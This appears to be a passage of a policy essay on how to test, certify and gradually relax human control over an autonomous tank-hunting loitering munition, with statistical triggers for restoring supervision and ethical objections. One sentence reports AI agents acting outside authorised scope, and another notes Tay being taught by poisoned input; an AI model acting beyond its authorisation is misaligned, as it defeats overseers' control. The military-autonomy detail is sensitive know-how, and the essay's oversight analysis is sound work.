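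Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% or less in snow. A 2021 benchmark by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested networks that classify land use from satellite images. In the region with the worst results, a network trained only on older images was right 32% of the time, compared with 49% for one whose training included newer images.

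Those figures are two to five years old, and Maven has changed since. Newer public measurements of military image recognition are scarce. ARI, relying on a podcast interview, says that Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on footage of Afghanistan and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022. The remedy was to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data, which takes time that a force may not have in the first days of a war.

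A small fall in the munition's accuracy can matter. Near the front, software that detects 99% of tanks and falsely flags 0.2% of other vehicles classifies about 99.7% of all vehicles correctly. If dust cuts detection to 90% and raises false flags to 1%, the software still classifies about 98% correctly, but the share of its engagements that target vehicles other than tanks rises from about 2% to about 9%.

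Conventional software has the same weakness. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in its software grew the longer the system ran. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time, but this one had run for more than 100. The error had shifted its search area for the missile by almost 700 m, and the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the next day.

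### When the software changes

Retraining a network on new pictures can change its answers on old ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one. After they trained it on adding two, it got most of the earlier sums wrong. Engineers can reduce this effect by mixing old examples with the new, but they still have to remeasure the error rate after an update.

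If a weapon keeps learning in service, an enemy could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from, as Areej warns in Homeland Security News Wire. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, so Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its release. A force can avoid the problem by freezing the weapon's software before launch and retraining it only on the ground, where testers can check the result.

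Leading developers reported in 2026 that general-purpose models used as planners or agents had sometimes acted outside the scope people had authorised. A good score on a planning test therefore does not show that a model will stay within its orders.

### What counts as a significant change

Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would require retesting after "significant" software updates but does not define the word. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required tests after changes to a system to confirm that critical safety features still work. NOTUS reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

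If engineers revised the munition's software every week and every revision counted as significant, testers would need nearly 200,000 live engagements a year. If no revision counted, the software could change entirely within a year and keep its original certificate.

Testers could instead run the old and new versions on the same recordings and have people check only the scenes where they disagree. Suppose the recordings show a million vehicles near the front, enough for about 100,000 engagements, and the new version makes no wrong attacks that the old one avoided. If the recordings are varied enough, testers can be 95% confident that the update added fewer than about 0.3 wrong attacks per 10,000 engagements.

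However, small increases can add up. Ten updates could each pass that check and together add 3 wrong engagements per 10,000, raising a munition's rate from 8 to 11. Testers should therefore compare each version with both the previous week's version and the last one that went through full live trials.

A rule could then tie the amount of testing to the kind of change:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
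| Display or record-keeping | Ground checks that attack decisions and the stop command are unaffected |
| Recogniser retrained for the same targets and places | Comparison on recordings, then a sample of live trials |
| New target type, sensor or attack logic | Full live trials in every affected condition |
| New region or enemy countermeasure, with the same software | New live trials for that condition |

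The last row is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has changed the weapon. Someone other than the developer should decide which row applies, since the developer saves money by calling a change minor.

The Pentagon's new software instruction helps a little. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that people have had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions since 8 September 2026. Teams must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to generate or test software. Those records would help testers trace a fault to the update that introduced it. But human review is less useful for a retrained network, because a reviewer can often work out what a line of code does but can't do the same with the network's millions of numbers.

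Waiting for a retest can also lead to deaths. Suppose new decoys raise the current version's error rate to 100 in 10,000, and early tests suggest that an update would lower it to 20. Keeping the current version because it is certified would mean five times as many wrong engagements. But its certificate doesn't cover the new decoys, so neither version should run without operators until testers have finished testing it against them.

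### One fault in every copy

All copies of the munition run the same software, so testers can pool trials from many of them. But any software fault the trials miss will be in every copy.

In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo found its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Two human drivers might also have made the same mistake, but that would have been much more of a coincidence.

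Trials can miss a fault that appears only in a certain place or on a certain date if they are held elsewhere or at other times. In February 2007, several F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation systems at about the time they crossed the International Date Line, and they followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Test flights over the continental United States could not have revealed the fault, however many were flown.

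Munitions in a group also cannot usefully check each other, because they share software. If one mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, another that sees it from the same angle will probably make the same mistake. Their agreement adds little evidence, although the operator may take it as confirmation.

A force can limit the damage by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first, or by launching fewer munitions at a time. Suppose local buses have a paint scheme that the software mistakes for camouflage. If a commander launches ten munitions and checks the strikes before launching another ninety, the fault can cause at most ten wrong engagements instead of a hundred. However, the pause between launches gives the enemy time to react.

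### Narrowing the gap

Testers can hire an independent team to play the enemy and use jamming, as Kelly's bill would require. The Senate committee's text would have DOT&E check that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association.

The team should have what a real enemy could get, including a recovered munition and time to study it. Because the team deliberately looks for failures, its results don't measure the error rate in normal use. But if it can raise wrong engagements from 8 to 300 in 10,000 with cheap paint, the lower figure is a poor basis for removing the operators. A rule could require the munition to stay within its limit under the worst attack the team finds in, say, three months. The team will still miss some attacks, and its findings will become outdated as the enemy invents new ones.

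Precise operating conditions help keep people from applying a test result to situations it doesn't cover. A certificate might cover open desert by day, without snow, with working satellite navigation and no recent reports of decoys. But the conditions on a long list are rarely all met. If each of six unrelated conditions holds on 90% of missions, all six hold on only about 53%. Commanders will be tempted to ignore conditions that rule out the munition on nearly half of missions, so the munition itself should check the conditions its sensors can measure, such as daylight.

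A munition can also carry software that compares each scene with its training pictures and blocks the attack if the scene looks too unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of 1,000 engagements take place in unfamiliar scenes, where 10% are wrong, and 8 in 10,000 are wrong in the rest. The overall error rate is then about 107 in 10,000. If the software blocks 80% of attacks in unfamiliar scenes and 5% in familiar ones, the error rate among the remaining attacks falls to about 31 in 10,000, and the force loses about 117 valid attacks. The new rate is a large improvement but still nearly four times the limit. The software would also do little against good decoys, which are designed to look familiar.

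### Who does the testing

All of this needs testers, and DOT&E has fewer than it did in early 2025. That May, Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists the office's posts by area. These add up to 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some. They add up to only 89 before the cuts, presumably because the list omits some of the 126. Land and expeditionary warfare, the area most likely to cover the munition, went from 19 posts to 5.

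DOT&E also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Even so, on GAO's breakdown, this works out to nearly four programmes per post, up from about three. Some staff took on programmes outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Members of the House and Senate armed services committees set out the critics' case in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Citing GAO, they write that the loss of contractors left staff without access to central test data for about two months. They also cite GAO's concern that the services may be using fast-track programmes to avoid operational testing. DOT&E oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes in one such track. New drones and AI systems seem especially likely to be fast-tracked, so the weapons whose test results go out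 of date soonest may get the least independent testing.

Outsiders can also see less of the test results. DOT&E's latest annual report is dated March 2026, but by 31 July the office had removed all its annual reports from its website, according to the letter. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Congress can reject the cut, and last year's defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

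KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after fielding. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office, which helps them, had filled three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

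Standard test methods could partly offset the shortage, since each programme would no longer have to invent its own. In NSPM-11, the White House set an early-October deadline for officials to submit such methods, but it is unclear whether they met it. The public may never see the full methods, because the memorandum allows classified versions and calls for publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

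### The case for faster approval

Hegseth justified the DOT&E cuts by saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His order projected savings of $300 million a year. The lawmakers wrote in their letter that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

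In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he argued more broadly that war now changes faster than the process that supports it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave a similar reason for a new directive to speed up its work.

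The pace of change is a good argument against slow tests. If an enemy changes its decoys every month, a two-year test programme will certify a system against decoys that are no longer in use. GAO found in December 2025 that the test policies covering most weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. But testing every version as it appears takes more testing capacity than one large test at the end, so the staff cuts are harder to defend.

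The Pentagon's alternative is to learn from use. Under Project Agincourt, its plan for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, it will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand or drop, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat exposes systems to the real enemy, weather and jamming that a test range lacks. But it is a much less reliable way to learn how often a munition hits a civilian bus than whether it destroys tanks, because there may be no one there to record the civilian strikes.

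It also matters who records the test results. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar new command its own authority to conduct operational tests. An organisation that exists to field autonomous weapons would help judge whether they are ready. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to avoid that kind of conflict, after scandals over operational testing that included failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The new command could still run its own fast trials if it had to give DOT&E the raw records, including those of strikes that hit the wrong target.

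## Lifting human control in stages, and restoring it

Because test results can go out of date, a force should reduce human control over the loitering munition in stages, starting where a mistake would do the least harm, and keep the means to restore that control. Directive 3000.09 and the three Senate bills concentrate on the decision to field a weapon. They do not set out steps for relaxing control afterwards, or an error count that would require restoring it.

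### The steps

The munition starts with no authority to fire. A reusable drone carries its camera and software over the real battlefield, and the software records each vehicle it would have attacked. A crew that cannot see those choices judges the same vehicles. Reviewers then settle disagreements using evidence that neither the software nor the crew had, such as footage from a later flight.

The crew and the software can agree and both be wrong, because look-alikes will fool both. Suppose the crew disagrees with the software in 200 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers find that the software was wrong in 3 of those 200 (all illustrative). If the software made no other errors, 3 in 10,000 would just meet the limit of 8 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But if reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,800 cases where the two agreed and find no errors, the 9,800 could still contain about 29. To show that the software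 meets the limit, reviewers would have to check nearly all of them.

The next step is to lift prior approval for one type of target in one area, such as tanks in open desert by day, while an operator watches and can abort. The limit on wrong engagements can be looser for this step than 8 in 10,000. On the earlier figures, prior approval blocks 76% of wrong engagements but also 24% of valid ones, because the link is down for 20% and operators wrongly reject 5% of the rest. Live supervision stops about 50% of wrong engagements and 4% of valid ones. If one wrong engagement is as bad as losing 100 valid ones, switching from approval to supervision is worthwhile once fewer than about 80 engagements in 10,000 are wrong. Testers could show that the munition meets this limit with fewer than 400 independent trials without a wrong engagement, compared with 3,800 for the stricter limit. At its present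 rate of 200 wrong engagements in 10,000, the munition would not qualify.

Once the munition meets the limit of 8 in 10,000, the force can reduce live supervision in steps. An operator might watch four munitions instead of one, then only those near roads or villages, then none. Supervised engagements from one step can supply part of the evidence for the next, as long as testers count the attacks on wrong targets that operators stopped.

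The shutdown command should stay even then, unless someone shows that it does harm. A radio signal could reveal the munition's location, for example, but that risk comes mostly from supervision, which requires the munition to transmit video to an operator. The munition can receive a stop command without transmitting, although the operator then gets no confirmation.

Attackers could also exploit the receiver. On the earlier figures, the command was worth keeping until errors fell to about 2 in 100,000. If an enemy learned to trigger it in 1 valid engagement in 100, that break-even rate would rise to about 20 in 10,000, and a munition that met the limit would perform better without the command. The force should try new keys or a simpler receiver before removing the command.

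### Who signs

The HALO Act in the U.S. Senate would require three officials to approve most autonomous weapons before fielding: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would also review any variant whose algorithms, targets, setting or expected enemy countermeasures differed materially from those of the approved version. Kelly's bill would have DOT&E certify unsupervised weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, when the design can still be changed but there is no evidence from service yet.

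These roles can be combined because each signature covers a different claim. DOT&E can certify the error rate, because it neither builds nor uses the weapon. The three officials can decide how bad a wrong engagement is compared with a missed valid one, and accept the remaining risk. The local commander can confirm that a mission falls within the tested conditions and that the operators are trained.

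| Step | Evidence needed | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly without authority to fire | Basic flight safety and a working stop command | Service test organisation and local commander |
| Lift prior approval for one target type and area | Fewer than 80 wrong in 10,000, and operators who catch planted errors | DOT&E, the three officials and the commander |
| Reduce live supervision | Fewer than 8 wrong in 10,000 in each set of conditions, and a record of supervised use | The same |
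| Remove the shutdown command | Tests showing that it costs more than it saves | Defense secretary, with notice to Congress |

### Machines that already act without approval

Supporters of autonomous weapons often point to ship defences. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, counts defending a ship against missiles and torpedoes among the lower-risk uses of autonomy, because there is relatively little nearby to hit by mistake.

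Ship guns show that a force can run a weapon automatically for decades and still take control back quickly, though not without risk. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down a US A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. The Patriot has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, as Hawley explained in his report for CNAS (2017), so its crew can already switch back to semi-automatic.

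We can learn little from ship guns about a munition that searches for targets on its own. A ship's gun fires at things approaching the ship at sea, and the crew is there to switch it off, while the munition looks for vehicles in places where civilians drive. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre compares such a munition to an Aegis ship that its crew has set to full automatic, turned towards enemy territory and abandoned.

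The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system goes further in taking control away from the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, it compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and prompts the pilot if it predicts a crash. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the jet upright, climbs and returns control. The case for the system was strong, since *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system took over.

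Its designers ranked preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, and the paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why. Pilots would presumably not have tolerated a system that kept taking the controls unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA flew 103 test flights before handing the work to the fighter programmes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Even if every flight had been perfect, counting each as one trial would show only that the system failed on fewer than about one flight in 35. Engineers could accept so few flights because the problem is mostly geometry, and no adversary is trying to deceive the system.

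The system is a precedent for letting a machine override a person to prevent harm, but it does not support letting a machine start an attack. The munition's closest equivalent is a block that stops attacks near a listed school even if the operator wants them.

### Approval in stages

Airliner rules are a good example of a numerical threshold that regulators loosened as evidence accumulated. US rules normally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) says the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes, but only over the North Pacific and only when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

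FAA's *Appendix K* sets the limits on engines that shut down in flight:

| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The usual route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service. An engine exactly at the 180-minute limit would average five shutdowns over that period, which is enough to detect an engine several times worse. The munition, at its own limit, would need 6,250 engagements to average five errors.

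The guidance that the 2007 rule replaced also required the airline to get approval, normally after 12 months of experience with the aircraft at each major step. A military could similarly approve both the munition and each unit that uses it, since a badly trained unit can make a good weapon dangerous.

Manufacturers must then keep the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months at or below the approved level, according to the regulation reposted by CustomsMobile. If the worldwide rate rises above target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will lower it, and can withdraw approval. The approach has worked well. Flights under these approvals grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

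But engine shutdowns are much easier to count than wrong engagements. The crew notices a shutdown at once, and the aircraft usually lands safely on the other engine, so the regulator can learn from hundreds of shutdowns without hundreds of crashes. No backup prevents the harm when a munition hits a bus. The nearest equivalent to a shutdown is an attack on a wrong target that an operator stops, and operators can no longer record these cases once supervision ends.

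The success of ETOPS also created pressure to grant approval sooner. With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced an "early ETOPS" route that doesn't require a service record. The manufacturer must instead show that the new aircraft lacks the flaws of earlier ones and put it through demanding tests. A munition maker could ask for the same treatment, but engineers often can't explain why a neural network mistook a tractor for a tank, whereas they can usually find out why an engine stopped.

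California applies staged approval to driverless cars. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles per testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The two phases for light vehicles total 100,000 miles, which ensures some experience but is too few to establish a death rate, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation calls for 275 million death-free miles.

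California's decision rests on a safety case and on whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Its stages therefore have no numerical safety threshold.

California's driverless-car permits are most useful as a precedent for taking permission back. In August 2023 the state halved the 300-car driverless fleet of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that in October a Cruise car was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian, and that the company did not disclose the full details. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately,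 but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). This returned Cruise to an earlier stage, partly on the grounds that it had misrepresented safety information.

### A rule for restoring supervision

A military could write the trigger in advance. Suppose the unsupervised munition errs at exactly its limit of 8 in 10,000. It will make 0.8 wrong engagements per 1,000 on average. If the average is m, the chance of three or more is close to:

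1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

For m = 0.8 that is just under 5%, so three wrong engagements in 1,000 are good grounds for suspecting that the munition has become worse. The table compares that trigger with a stricter one of two:

| True error rate | Average errors in 1,000 | Chance of three or more | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10,000 (half the limit) | 0.4 | 1% | 6% |
| 8 in 10,000 (the limit) | 0.8 | 5% | 19% |
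| 16 in 10,000 (double) | 1.6 | 22% | 48% |
| 80 in 10,000 (tenfold) | 8 | 99% | Over 99% |

A trigger of three errors catches a tenfold worsening almost every time but misses a doubling nearly four times in five. A second, slower trigger of 14 errors in 10,000 engagements would help, because it would be reached only about 3% of the time if the error rate were at the limit, but about 73% of the time if the rate had doubled. At the doubled rate, the munition would make about 16 wrong engagements over that period, so the force needs the faster trigger as well.

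The force should restore supervision as soon as the third error occurs, without waiting for the 1,000th engagement. If the error rate rises tenfold, the third error comes after 375 engagements on average.

There is a case for restoring supervision at a trigger of two instead of three. Supervising 1,000 engagements unnecessarily loses about 40 valid ones, while leaving 1,000 unsupervised after a tenfold worsening allows about 4 wrong engagements that operators would have prevented, which is as bad as losing 400 valid ones. But false alarms add up. Over ten batches of 1,000, a munition exactly at the limit has an 88% chance of setting off a trigger of two at least once, compared with 38% for a trigger of three. Commanders who see supervision return for no apparent reason may start looking for ways around the rule.

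The force should restore human supervision after certain events, regardless of how many errors the system has made. These include a strike on a full bus and two similar errors on the same night, which may come from a fault in every copy of the software. Withheld or missing records should also be grounds for restoring supervision, as they were for Cruise. If investigators know the cause and it affects only one area, the force can restore control there alone. Otherwise, it should do so everywhere.

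Restoring human control should require one signature, from either the commander or DOT&E, while lifting it again should require all the signatures and new evidence. The HALO Act would impose a similar one-time duty. After the act takes effect, the defense secretary would have to review weapons already in use and immediately stop using any that he could not attest were compliant. But the same clause also calls for any justification for "continued use", so it is unclear whether he would have to stop using them. Either way, the duty depends on compliance with the bill, not on how often the weapon errs.

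Commanders can already tighten control quickly with standard orders. Blaze Media's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) describes three used in air defence. "Weapons free" allows crews to fire at anything not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The column suggests applying these orders to autonomous weapons, with "hold" in cities so that a person authorises each engagement. That would work only if the weapon still had a radio and a mode that waits for approval.

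### Why the count may be too low

The trigger depends on someone finding out about every wrong engagement. If the force records only one in five, a tenfold rise in the error rate produces an average of 1.6 recorded errors in 1,000 engagements, and the trigger catches the rise only 22% of the time. Khan and Gopal investigated airstrikes in Iraq on the ground and found a rate of civilian deaths about 30 times as high as the coalition's figures implied. With a gap that large, the trigger would miss a tenfold rise more than 99% of the time.

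Such gaps have ordinary causes. An unsupervised munition may send no video, its explosion destroys its camera, and the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines. The unit that launched it has little reason to look for a mistake. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams may also have removed people who would have investigated. Kelly's bill would create an office to coordinate such investigations.

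Errors can also enter the records as successes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). People made that decision, so the case is not a failure of an autonomous weapon. But if the downed aircraft had belonged to someone who never reported it missing, it might still be logged as a destroyed missile.

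The Navy knew within minutes that something had gone wrong, and nobody died, so the aviators could describe what happened. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the 152-page investigation still took about a year to publish. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the strike group. If the munition's error rate rose tenfold and it made 1,000 engagements a month, waiting a year for a final report would mean about 96 more wrong engagements. The trigger should therefore count credible reports, and investigators can remove the mistaken ones later.

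### What an incident repository should record

Under Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, the defense secretary would run the incident repository, which would also cover malfunctions, near misses and failures in the interaction between operator and machine. The HALO Act would have DOT&E run a similar repository. That seems better, because the secretary's department also has to defend the weapon's record.

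A list of incidents isn't enough to calculate a rate. Three wrong engagements mean one thing in 1,000 and another in 100,000, so the repository also needs every engagement that went well. For each one, it should hold:

- the software version, place, time, weather and state of the radio link;
- what the munition identified, with the picture it used;
- what the operator saw and did, if there was an operator;
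- what the munition actually hit, who checked, and how confident they were.

The engagement log should keep the original classification alongside any correction, so that analysts can see how often an "enemy vehicle" turned out to be something else. Unchecked engagements should go in a separate column, because counting them as correct would let a unit improve its record by not investigating. If investigators can check only some strikes, someone outside the unit should choose them at random, because the easiest sites to reach are probably not the ones with the most civilians.

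The munition has to transmit the picture before impact. A short burst at lock-on would be harder to detect than continuous video, but a munition that transmits nothing leaves almost no evidence of its own.

Kelly wants the repository to follow aviation's example and let operators report concerns "without fear of reprisal". In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and has no power to punish them. A military repository may also need to be run by a body that cannot punish operators, because an operator who expects a court-martial will not report a near miss that nobody else saw.

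### Keeping the means to restore control

A rule can require a force to restore supervision overnight, but the force may no longer have enough operators to do it. Suppose a force keeps 200 munitions in the air around the clock. With one operator per munition and three shifts a day, it needs 600 operators to supervise them all. If it has cut that number to 60 since lifting supervision, it can supervise only 20 munitions at a time and would have to ground the other 180 to obey the rule. During a battle, a commander would be under great pressure to ignore the rule instead.

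If a manufacturer leaves out the video link to save money, it is hard to add one later to munitions already in storage. Operators who no longer identify targets themselves may also lose the skill. Kelly's bill would address part of this by requiring regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and carry out engagements manually.

Long-distance aviation faced a similar problem. The FAA noted that airlines were flying more remote routes while the US military had abandoned long-standing diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. It required airlines to plan each flight around airports that were available.

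A force could likewise allow unsupervised use only while it keeps a reserve of trained operators and radio-equipped munitions large enough for its most important missions. It could also choose 5% of missions at random and supervise them as before. That would keep the operators in practice, give testers fresh data on errors, and show whether the radio links still work. Based on the earlier figures, the force would lose only about 2 valid engagements in every 1,000.

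Even a full reserve would not help much under heavy jamming, because the restored operators would seldom have a working link. The restoration rule therefore needs a second option, such as limiting the munition to areas without civilian traffic or grounding it until the jamming stops. California's regulator can similarly restrict a driverless fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather in which it operates.

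## Arguments for and against tying human control to reliability

Lifting human control over the loitering munition in stages makes sense only if a low enough error rate justifies it. Some people think it does, while others think no error rate could. A third group accepts a threshold but thinks waiting for the munition to meet it is too risky for an army at war.

### The case for a threshold

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he pointed out that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It also feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

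Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He did not claim that machines using it were ready. He has supported a moratorium until they outperform soldiers, so his threshold is in effect human performance.

A governor can only apply rules to what the sensors report. If the recogniser labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor will allow the attack. An army could also put the same governor on a weapon that a soldier controls, which would restrain angry soldiers without removing careful ones. So, as with the munition and its supervisor, the case for removing human control requires the autonomous weapon to outperform a soldier with a governor, not just a soldier without one.

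The same problem affects a legal argument for thresholds. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If an unsupervised munition would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, a force that refuses to use it seems to neglect that duty.

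Suppose that in 10,000 attacks, drone crews would make 30 wrong engagements, the munition alone 8, and the munition with an operator 4. The duty then favours the supervised munition, and it favours the unsupervised one over the drone crews only where supervision is impossible. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An operator's check is feasible if the operator has a working link and enough time, so this verification duty could require an operator even after the munition has met its threshold. But "feasible" allows for military considerations, and a commander could argue that supervision would prevent too many valid attacks.

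A third argument is that a public number would constrain officials in a way that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes a similar complaint in *The End of the Loop* about "human in the loop", which he says has no qualitative threshold for how much a person must do. He worries that the phrase encourages policymakers to add a person to the process and do nothing more. He would replace it with "meaningful human control", a phrase that Horowitz says the US government has consistently opposed as unrealistic.

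The vagueness of the current standard makes it hard to tell whether it has changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Hegseth's January AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But the memo left in place Directive 3000.09, which contains that requirement. If the rule had been a limit of 8 wrong engagements in 10,000, Hegseth could not have raised it to 80 without stating the new number.

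Officials may also treat meeting a reliability threshold as proof that a weapon is lawful, and ignore whatever the test did not count. Publishing the threshold does not help much if the test conditions and the error count are secret. These are good reasons to make the threshold a minimum requirement, so that officials can still refuse a weapon that meets it.

### Objections to any threshold

**Responsibility.** In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets is wrong because nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths they cause. He reasoned that the programmers cannot fully predict what a learning system will do and may have warned the army about its limits. The commander did not choose the target, and the machine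 cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

The usual reply is that a commander who launches a weapon with a known error rate is responsible for taking that risk. Horowitz, for example, says that if an aircraft hunts enemy bombers without a pilot's approval, the commander who authorised the mission would be accountable. Testing strengthens this reply, because a commander can hardly claim to be surprised by an error if the weapon was certified with an expected rate of 8 wrong engagements in 10,000.

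Responsibility for a risk is still weaker than responsibility for a particular death. If a commander launches a certified munition within its tested conditions and it hits a bus, the commander has probably committed no crime, and a court would have nobody to convict. Often nobody is convicted after a human error either. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that those involved had not known the building was a hospital.

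Sparrow's objection is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody has measured. An override may not answer it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" between people and what their machines do. An operator with two seconds to press abort could be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance to stop.

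Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued on grounds of dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, whoever kills a person should at least recognise that the target is human and decide that the killing is justified. Software that matches a pattern does neither, so it wrongs the person it kills even when the target is lawful. Ramos, the former Ranger officer, similarly writes that computers process arrays of pixels and do not see a child.

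Critics reply that soldiers have long killed people they never saw, with artillery, mines and cruise missiles. They add that a civilian might prefer a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by a machine to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by a thoughtful soldier. The first reply shows that the objection also applies to many older weapons, but this doesn't refute the objection, since someone could consistently oppose mines as well. The second implies that protecting dignity may lead to more deaths, which defenders of the objection have to accept or deny.

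No error rate, however low, can answer this objection, because it applies even to correct engagements. Meeting it would require a person to consider the target and approve the attack beforehand, so neither an abort button nor a shutdown command would be enough. The objection applies most clearly to weapons that hunt individual people and does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. The tank-hunting munition falls between the two, since a tank usually has a crew.

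Human Rights Watch argues that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't pick up subtle clues to what people intend. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Part of this argument is a prediction about performance that a test could disprove.

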